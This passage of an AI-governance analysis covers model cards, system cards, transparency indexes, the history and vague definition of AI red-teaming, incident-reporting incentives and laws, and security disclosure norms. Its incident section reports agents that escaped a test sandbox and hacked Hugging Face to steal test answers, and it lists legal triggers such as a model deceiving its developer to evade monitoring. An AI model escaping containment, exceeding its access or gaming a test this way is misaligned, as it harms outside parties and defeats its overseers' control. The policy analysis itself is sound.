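If a good card brought a model more users, developers would have a reason to write one without any rule. Liang and colleagues tested whether it did in November 2022. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left unchanged.

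Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, no more than in their comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 48%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads, so it doesn't explain the difference very well. The study is too small to settle whether the cards increased downloads, and it didn't measure whether anyone used a model more safely.

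Popular models tend to have longer cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 Hugging Face models with the bottom 80% and found that the popular ones also had more code examples and more links to papers and code. This doesn't show that the cards made them popular, since well-resourced companies can produce both good models and good documentation. Code examples also help people use a model, which gives developers a reason to include them that they don't have for listing the model's faults.

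### From two pages to system cards

Large developers made the card much longer. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and one of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. Most of these pages describe safety testing, including red-team results, which were not part of Mitchell's template.

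Developers on Hugging Face mostly write about training in their model cards and seldom about limitations. System cards often leave out the training details. OpenAI wrote at length about GPT-4's risks but declined to disclose its size, its training data or how it was trained, citing competition and safety. System cards also have no shared template, so there is no blank field to show readers that something is missing.

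Developers' own model cards and system cards can be late because people have to write them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told reporters that it wasn't a frontier model. Grok 4 also came out without one. An almost empty Hugging Face page at least appears on the day of release, while a thorough report published three weeks later doesn't help people who started relying on the model in the meantime.

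### Rising and falling disclosure

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored large developers on 100 disclosure criteria about how they build a model, how it works and how customers use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the first edition covered ten companies and that the best scores were between 47 and 54.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. All eight companies in both editions improved, by 19 points on average, though AI21 Labs gained 50 and OpenAI gained 1. Public comparison may have pushed companies to disclose more. The researchers had also started asking companies to submit information themselves, so some of the gain came from better collection of what companies were willing to disclose.

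Then the average fell to about 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop overstates how much companies retreated, because the researchers had replaced some of the 100 indicators and made others harder, and four of the thirteen companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, were new to the index. AI21 Labs, which was in all three editions, went from 25 to 75 and then to 66.

The 2025 ranking is more informative than the average, because every company faced the same questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five share a reason to avoid scoring badly but have little reason to stand out. That kind of peer pressure would get companies to publish something, but it wouldn't make them keep improving.

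### What EU law took from the card and what it added

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched duties in the draft EU AI Act, such as describing a model's capabilities and limitations, to sections of a model card. Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand it. The EU's code of practice provides a Model Documentation Form for this purpose.

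| Subject | Original template | Typical Hugging Face card | EU form and related duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Yes, with uses to avoid | A heading, often with little under it | Yes |
| Training data | If possible | Among the better-covered topics | Yes, plus a public summary |
| Results for each group | Yes, the main demand | Usually only overall scores | No |
| Risks and ethics | Yes | Seldom | A separate safety report, for the most powerful models |
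| Computing power and energy | No | Seldom | Yes |

The Act is strictest about training data, where Mitchell's template was most lenient, and the form omits the breakdown of results by group, which was the template's main purpose. Anyone can read a model card, but the completed form goes to authorities and business customers who ask for it. Signatories must keep each version for ten years. The code only encourages companies to publish the form, whereas California's law requires large developers to publish transparency reports.

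So far, companies that signed the code score only slightly higher on the transparency index, mostly for information about how customers use a model, and they may have been more open before they signed. The documentation duties also exempt most open-source models, except those powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, so most people who upload to Hugging Face will never fill in the form. A technical standard might reach them instead, and *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) has already compared Hugging Face's cards with a draft standard from September 2025.

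### Why the default fills some fields and not others

The environmental section shows the effect of defaults. In Liang and colleagues' data, 639 cards had this section, and software had written about 85% of them, because two automated training tools recorded carbon emissions and inserted a standard paragraph. A program can do this for anything it measures during training, with almost no extra effort. But a person has to report that a model performs badly on Scottish accents, or that someone might use it to screen job applicants.

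Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* says that a proper card needs input from a developer, a project organiser and someone who understands technology's effects on society, such as a lawyer or ethicist. One person can fill all three roles, but a hobbyist probably won't. In Bhat and colleagues' sample, GitHub developers who had chosen the model card format covered more of the template than Hugging Face developers, whose documentation was labelled a model card automatically. People who choose the format probably already care more about documentation.

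Reminders while people work might help a little. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that shows data scientists the empty sections of a model card next to their code. In a small lab study with 16 participants, people who had the tool thought more carefully about ethical concerns, though nobody's release depended on the answers. Hugging Face could go further and reject any upload with a blank limitations field, but developers could get past that check with one vague sentence unless someone read it.

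## Why red-teaming spread without a shared definition

Model cards came with a template, and companies writing safety frameworks could start from Anthropic's, but red-teaming reached most AI developers as little more than a name. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recall in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Eleven months after ChatGPT's release, President Biden included the term in an executive order. In 2026, researchers still disagreed about what it covers.

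### From war games to chatbots

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. American military planners used the same colours during the Cold War, when the "red team" played the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the US National Security Agency had teams that attacked classified systems to find their weaknesses, and in the 1990s other organisations hired outside experts to do similar work.

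A security red team can usually tell whether it has succeeded, such as when its goal is to reach certain files. AI developers extended the term to cover provoking a chatbot into hateful, false or dangerous answers, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Success is much harder to judge in these tests because people often disagree about which answers are harmful.

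Researchers were recommending red-teaming for AI well before ChatGPT. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed open questions about it, including who should run the exercises, whether they could catch most serious vulnerabilities, and how organisations would share what they learned. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) urged developers to run red-teaming exercises and pool their methods. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) reported that more developers were using red teams but seldom shared their experience.

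The first large published red-teaming efforts came in 2022, and each used the term for a different method. At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one language model write questions that might provoke another into a bad answer. OpenAI invited specialists from various fields to test its image generator DALL-E 2. At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly".

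Ganguli and colleagues reported their method in unusual detail, including its problems. They deliberately let the crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated the success of each from 0 to 4. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks again. Agreement between attackers and reviewers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised the figure only to 0.49. The researchers wrote that they had worked "in isolation" and would have benefited from shared answers to basic questions, such as who should red-team and what counts as a successful attempt.

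### What happens in an exercise

The organisers of a red-team exercise choose what to look for, give testers some form of access to the model, and record what the testers find. The developer then decides what to fix and what to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six exercises from 2022 and 2023. Four tested DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Anthropic's Claude 2, one was the crowdworker study at Anthropic, and one took place at the hacker conference DEF CON, where more than 2,000 volunteers attacked several companies' models.

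| Step | How the six exercises differed |
|---|---|
| Scope | Some looked for particular dangers, such as risks to national security, and others for any "harmful" behaviour |
| Access | Most testers used the model through an ordinary software interface, while some experts got versions without safeguards |
| Testers | Chosen experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models |
| Time | Between 30 and 50 minutes per task for crowdworkers and visitors, and six or seven months of testing before release for two models |
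| Record | Organisers usually reported what they paid crowdworkers, but not what expert or automated testing cost |
| Fix | Developers often gave few details, and none decided against releasing the model |
| Publication | Half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and one to a full set of attacks |

Developers may work differently now, but these choices still affect what a red team can find. Testers who are short of time tend to repeat what works. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid per task, reused one template asking for an insulting word for some group beginning with a given letter. None of the 38,961 attacks asked the assistant to write malicious code, although its training data included code. Experts with more time can follow up harder problems, but the problems they notice depend partly on which experts the organisers choose. OpenAI recruited more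 than 50 experts for GPT-4, and Gillespie and colleagues note that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms.

Testers who work for the company may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to launch. Outside testers might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it.

Without a shared definition, a developer could truthfully announce that it had red-teamed a model after an afternoon of testing by conference visitors or six months of testing by specialists.

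### Attempts to pin the term down

Feffer and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet" or "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They conclude that offering it as the answer to every risk comes close to theatre. But they found that testers in all six exercises they examined had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to miss. They object mainly to the claims people make for red-teaming.

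They also reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and on jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards. Of these, 69 dealt only with outputs that people disagree about whether to call harmful, such as hate speech or violent images. Another 19 dealt only with outputs that people agree are harmful, such as leaked private data, and the rest covered both kinds or neither. Most of the papers therefore focused on the kind of output for which it is hardest to say whether an attack has worked.

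Later writers have tried to define the term in different ways. Majumdar and colleagues want to recover the older military sense, in which a red team challenges a plan's assumptions. They distinguish testing the model from examining the whole system around it, from the first idea to retirement, and would have the red team ask at the start whether the problem needs AI. That is a sensible question, but regulators would find it even harder to check compliance with a definition this broad.

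*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) focuses more narrowly on jailbreaking and examines when two attack success rates (the share of attempts that get through) can be meaningfully compared. It also quotes a complaint by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, about "a lack of clarity" over what AI red-teaming is. Feffer and colleagues had quoted the same complaint two years earlier.

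*Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming inside organisations, reports that the practice has become increasingly hard to distinguish from auditing and content moderation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that testers mostly cover risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on an official definition. In April 2025 they registered a project to write guidance on AI red-teaming, and the Serbian standards institute's page on it, ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, lists definitions and terminology first in the project's scope. In August 2026 the German standards body's page, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still listed the project as an approved work item, which is an early stage of drafting.

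### What governments have required

The White House pledge of July 2023 already included red-teaming. That October, Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Much of the definition closely follows *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, so the drafters probably worked from that report or from something that borrowed from it. But the report's definition had testers adopt an attacker's mindset, while the order's said they would usually use adversarial methods but, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, didn't require them to. The order's definition also covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour, so much ordinary quality testing could qualify as red-teaming.

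The order also required companies developing a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to notify the government when training it and share the results of all their red-team safety tests, according to the White House fact sheet that The CyberWire quotes. A duty to share results doesn't specify which tests a company must run. A company that tested little would have had little to report, and the definition of red-teaming was so broad that officials would have struggled to say what was missing.

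President Biden's order told federal agencies to write the missing guidance, and the US standards agency, NIST, asked for public comments. Companies, academics and civil society groups asked NIST for a clearer definition, and Feffer and colleagues note that even firms with red-teaming experience wanted concrete guidance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

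European legislators chose a different term. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The purpose is also narrower than in Biden's order, since the testing must aim to identify and reduce systemic risks. Providers must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but the ISO guidance was still in its early stages when the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. Until such protocols exist, providers have a lot of room to decide what counts as adequate testing.

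In the United States, government testing now depends on agreements with companies. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date to August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The government unit behind them was the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). NIST announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined and that CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is better access than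 most testers had in the 2022 and 2023 exercises. NIST calls this work "evaluation" and doesn't mention red-teaming in the announcement, so the agreements don't seem to depend on a shared definition of the term.

The government's interest grew after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary testing framework. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that ten days later the government used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing would take that action into account.

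The White House finished the framework on 3 August. It tests models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But officials hadn't disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. When a company passes, outsiders can't tell whether the test was demanding.

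### Did the loose definition help?

A loose label is easy to adopt because each organisation can apply it to work it already does. A security department that runs break-in tests, researchers who generate difficult questions automatically and staff who check for offensive text can all call their work red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues found some signs of this, since evaluators had used the name for early, open-ended exploration of what a model could do. They also cite a survey of AI experts in which 98% agreed, at least somewhat, that labs trying to build human-level AI should commission outside red teams before releasing powerful models. Such wide agreement is easier to reach when nobody has to specify how much time the outside teams get or what happens if they object.

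Developers also seem to have adopted the name "red-teaming" more readily than its methods. Majumdar and colleagues complain of a disconnect between AI red-teaming and decades of practice in computer security, where teams track each flaw, rank it by risk and check that the fix works. If security professionals had done most to spread red-teaming, we would expect developers to have adopted more of these habits. The pattern fits better with what DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic pressure, in which organizations copy each other when they are unsure what works.

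Other factors could also explain why red-teaming spread so fast. Business customers want chatbots that don't invent answers, and Gillespie and colleagues describe strong financial, reputational and regulatory incentives to set up red teams quickly. Developers might have adopted a strictly defined practice just as quickly, but we can't tell because none was available at the time.

The evidence that a loose definition makes red-teaming hard to require is stronger. The drafters of Biden's order had to leave the procedures for later, and the EU's duty relies on protocols that standards bodies are still writing. Legislators can still pass such a duty, as the EU did, but it is then hard for an official to decide whether a particular company's testing was good enough.

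There is a good case that a loose definition suits a young method. A regulator who had written the state of the art into rules in 2022 might have required crowdworkers to hold short conversations with a chatbot, which would be of little use for testing a model that can break into computer systems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warned that if everyone tested in the same way, they could share the same blind spots and a false sense of security. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, and NIST says its 2026 agreements were drafted for flexibility.

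But most of this argument is about how to test, and developers could keep that freedom while reporting their tests in a standard way. Feffer and colleagues propose that every report should at least state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model went through. Reporting these would not commit developers to a particular kind of attack, and it would let readers tell an afternoon of testing from six months of it. The argument that red-teaming is new also weakens with time. Researchers asked in 2018 who should do the testing and how to share the lessons, and developers have had eight years to agree on an answer.

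## Why AI incident reporting waited for a mandate

Developers copied safety frameworks, system cards and the word "red-teaming" partly because these made them look careful. Reporting an incident makes a developer look careless, even if its rivals have had the same accident and kept quiet, and it became a regular duty only through legislation in Europe and the United States.

### Why a company that reports alone loses

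Two hypothetical rival developers, A and B, have each had an AI agent accidentally wipe a customer's files, and each must decide whether to publish an account of what happened. Publishing saves the other company $3 million, because its engineers can fix the same fault before it happens again, but costs the publisher $2 million in legal fees and lost sales. If only one company publishes, it loses a further $1 million of business to the other, which now looks safer.

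| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gains $1m, B gains $1m | A loses $3m, B gains $4m |
| A stays silent | A gains $4m, B loses $3m | Neither gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A is $3 million better off staying silent. If B reports, A gets $4 million by staying silent instead of $1 million by reporting. If B stays silent, A breaks even by staying silent instead of losing $3 million by reporting. B is in the same position, so both stay silent, although each would be $1 million better off if both reported.

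Real developers deal with each other for years, which gives them some chance to cooperate. But there are more than two of them, and much of the benefit goes to the public, who can't pay for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes a further obstacle. Companies and insurers worried about liability can prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and keep investigators' findings secret so that they don't become evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, but there is little reason to expect AI companies to behave differently.

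A law can change this calculation by penalising silence. In the example, reporting becomes the better choice only if a company expects to lose more than $3 million by staying silent. If one in ten concealed incidents comes to light, the fine has to exceed $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the fine alone wouldn't be enough here. The state's protections for employees who raise concerns may matter more, because they make incidents harder to conceal.

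### What the press-based databases catch

Without reports from companies, the public record has depended mostly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects incidents that people submit, nearly always from news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news coverage, and an independent project called AIAAIC keeps a similar collection.

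An incident must get through six filters to reach an AI incident database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, one in 64 would end up in the database. Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely vary. For example, if an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that goes viral, the incident has a very good chance of being included.

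Incident collections record slow harms poorly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children from three such collections and warns that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone can report. All of the incidents came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account. The collections also rely mostly on English-language sources.

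Even the amount of coverage in the AI Incident Database is misleading. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the number of articles attached to an incident often depends on one prolific submitter. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

Disclosure rules written for investors don't fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI was private and so outside the sample, but it was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. That ranking partly reflects OpenAI's fame, since reporters write about it more than about most companies. Incident databases are good evidence that a type of failure happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens or whether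 a particular developer is improving.

### Letting outsiders report flaws

Outsiders who find a flaw in a model face different incentives. They get the credit for finding it, and the developer gets the bad publicity. Software security has long relied on such people, who report a flaw privately and publish it after a deadline. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed three borrowings from that field:

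- Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form, so that developers could reproduce and rank them.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes covering many kinds of flaw, with a legal safe harbour for researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

Unlike most incident reports, a flaw report can arrive before anyone is hurt. Developers have adopted flaw reporting in part. Anthropic, for example, has paid selected researchers since 2024 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics. But companies running such programmes choose which flaws to pay for. Legal protection for researchers has lagged too. Longpre and other researchers complained in 2024 that companies' terms of service discouraged good-faith safety testing, and that the safe harbours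 they did offer mostly covered conventional security research.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that OpenAI had formal response plans for safety incidents, but it found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also notes that there is little research on supporting voluntary reports from people without technical knowledge.

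### The duties and what triggers them

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) observe in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four triggers:

- Someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
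- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. This means, roughly, a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, through help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or the model's escape from control.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
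- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers do not have to report the theft of model weights to California if nobody was hurt, even if the stolen model is the most capable in the state. The reporting duty applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

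In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice turns this into deadlines for the companies that sign it. It sets them by type of harm in its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025):

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
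| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A report of a security breach is due sooner than a report of a death, perhaps because the drafters considered how quickly each kind of harm can spread. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, says a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

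The regimes also start their clocks differently:

| Regime | Applies from | Who must be told | Deadline | Clock starts when the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| New York | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Learns of it or reasonably believes it happened |
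| Illinois | January 2027 | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | 72 hours | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU code | August 2025 | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 to 15 days | Becomes aware that its model was involved |

California requires a report only once there is a definite incident, whereas New York's law uses the wording "reasonably believe". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's legislators won that wording in late negotiations with the governor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar test in Illinois. California and Illinois also set a shorter deadline for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which developers must report to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

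### One incident under four regimes

Suppose that in March 2027 a large American developer that has signed the EU code discovers that one of its AI agents has broken into a Belgian hospital's computers. The agent runs on a frontier model that the developer sells in Europe, and it was doing routine office work. It copied patient files and altered some allergy records, but did not try to hide this from the developer. The day of the discovery is day 0. On day 7 a patient dies after doctors rely on an altered record, and the developer hears about it the same day.

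| Regime | After the break-in | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing | Office of Emergency Services by day 22 |
| New York | Nothing | Department of Financial Services by day 10 |
| Illinois | Nothing | Emergency management agency and Attorney General by day 10 |
| EU code | AI Office by day 5 | AI Office by day 17 |

The three states' laws don't require the developer to report the incident during the first week, because nobody has been hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. After the death, the incident probably counts as a "loss of control", though California's statute doesn't define that phrase.

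California's 24-hour rule doesn't require a warning in the first week either, when one could save the patient. The rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death, and the break-in doesn't become one until it injures someone. If other altered records are still in use on day 7, the developer must warn an appropriate authority by day 8. A sensible company would have called the hospital on day 0, and other laws might require that.

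The European column would be less certain for an unreleased model, such as the one in the best-known real incident, because the Act's duties apply to models that providers place on the EU market.

### The breach that California's law did not cover

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, one of them unreleased, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models escaped their isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

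Arnold and Llerena doubt that OpenAI had to report any of this. There was no known injury, so only the deception trigger could apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, and the test wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But it is much harder to argue that the breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk as the law defines it. An official at the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

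OpenAI still published an account, but keeping quiet had become risky because Hugging Face had already gone public. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. This looks like the imitation that the payoff table rules out, but a rival with a similar story no longer stood out once OpenAI had disclosed its own. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Reporters uncovered at least one incident before the company mentioned it, when Reuters tied OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May.

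OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they agreed to look at only 18 days of activity and not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Disclosure didn't stop California's Attorney General from suing OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under unfair-competition and public-nuisance law and calls the company's public statements about the attack "self-serving". The state might well have sued anyway, given how public the attack was. But other developers' lawyers will have noticed the suit, and Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, forthcoming companies attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

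In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to request changes to the law. The company may have changed its mind after a bad summer. It also had a commercial reason, since a company that has already faced the consequences of disclosure gains if its rivals have to disclose too. The state went further in November, when *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, recommended wider incident reporting after "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

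There are no published figures on how many reports California has received, and the first official summary is due from 1 January 2027. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York and Illinois have no reports to count yet, and there seems to be no published figure for the EU.

### Will mandated reports be worth reading?

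A company that reports under threat of a penalty has an incentive to write as little as possible, and the state laws make this easy. A report in California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It need not include the details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want about the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the agents ran before anyone noticed, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

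This thinness comes partly from how the laws were drafted. Signatories to the EU code must provide a root cause analysis, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. California makes follow-up reports optional. Requiring every detail in the first report would be a mistake, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that a developer may not know at first how many users it has harmed, and suggests leaving such facts for later submissions.

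Defenders of mandates reply that companies will write more freely if the reports stay confidential. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised totals. EU aviation rules are a stronger precedent. They require airlines and others to report safety occurrences, but also remove identifying details and protect people who report honest mistakes from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites this as evidence that reporting can be both mandatory and non-punitive.

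California requires companies to report incidents and keeps the reports secret, but it does not protect the companies from punishment. Nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it, so a cautious lawyer would still keep it short. Reports from a dozen large developers are also harder to anonymize than reports from thousands of flights, because readers can often guess which company had the accident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narratives with broad categories that each contain enough reports to hide any one of them. That protects the company but removes much of the detail that would make the reports useful.

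The case for narrow triggers is that officials can read a few serious reports properly and companies won't have to report every embarrassment. But if a law requires reports only after mass casualties, officials will already know about them from the news. Arnold and Llerena would instead require brief reports on a wide range of surprising events and save the heavier paperwork for the worst ones. A wide duty needs a clear definition, which is hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. California's deception trigger is both narrow and unclear, so it has the drawbacks of both approaches.

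A mixed system might avoid some of these problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that preceded SB 53, suggested combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the businesses and people using their models. Officials could then check a developer's report against what its customers saw. SB 53 lets the public file reports, but it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review only those from developers.

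## How security researchers enforced disclosure rules without a law

Software companies have much the same reason to keep quiet about security flaws as AI developers have to keep quiet about accidents. But outsiders find many of the flaws and can publish them without the company's consent. From 2000 onwards, security researchers used that threat to establish a routine now known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker (the vendor) and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. Governments began making parts of this routine compulsory only after it was common practice.

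### From mailing lists to deadlines

Carnegie Mellon University opened the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. Researchers could report flaws to the centre, which didn't publish flaws that had no fix. Other researchers preferred public mailing lists, especially Bugtraq, where subscribers were openly discussing flaws by 1993. These dates come from *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history compiled by disclose.io, a project that writes standard legal terms for security research.

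In 2000 a researcher who used the name Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a set of rules for reporting security flaws. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, released that October, gave a vendor five working days to answer a report and required updates at least every five working days after that. If the vendor went silent, the researcher could publish the flaw. The first deadline was only for a reply, but some vendors misread it and protested that they couldn't fix a flaw in five days. Rain Forest Puppy reminded them in a Q&A that without the policy they weren't entitled to any notice.

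CERT/CC set its own deadline in the same month. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that from 9 October the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It could move the date in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, reported for CNET that a CERT/CC official called the policy a "middle-of-the-road decision", since the centre would describe flaws but not publish exploits, the code that shows how to attack them. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still gives vendors 45 days.

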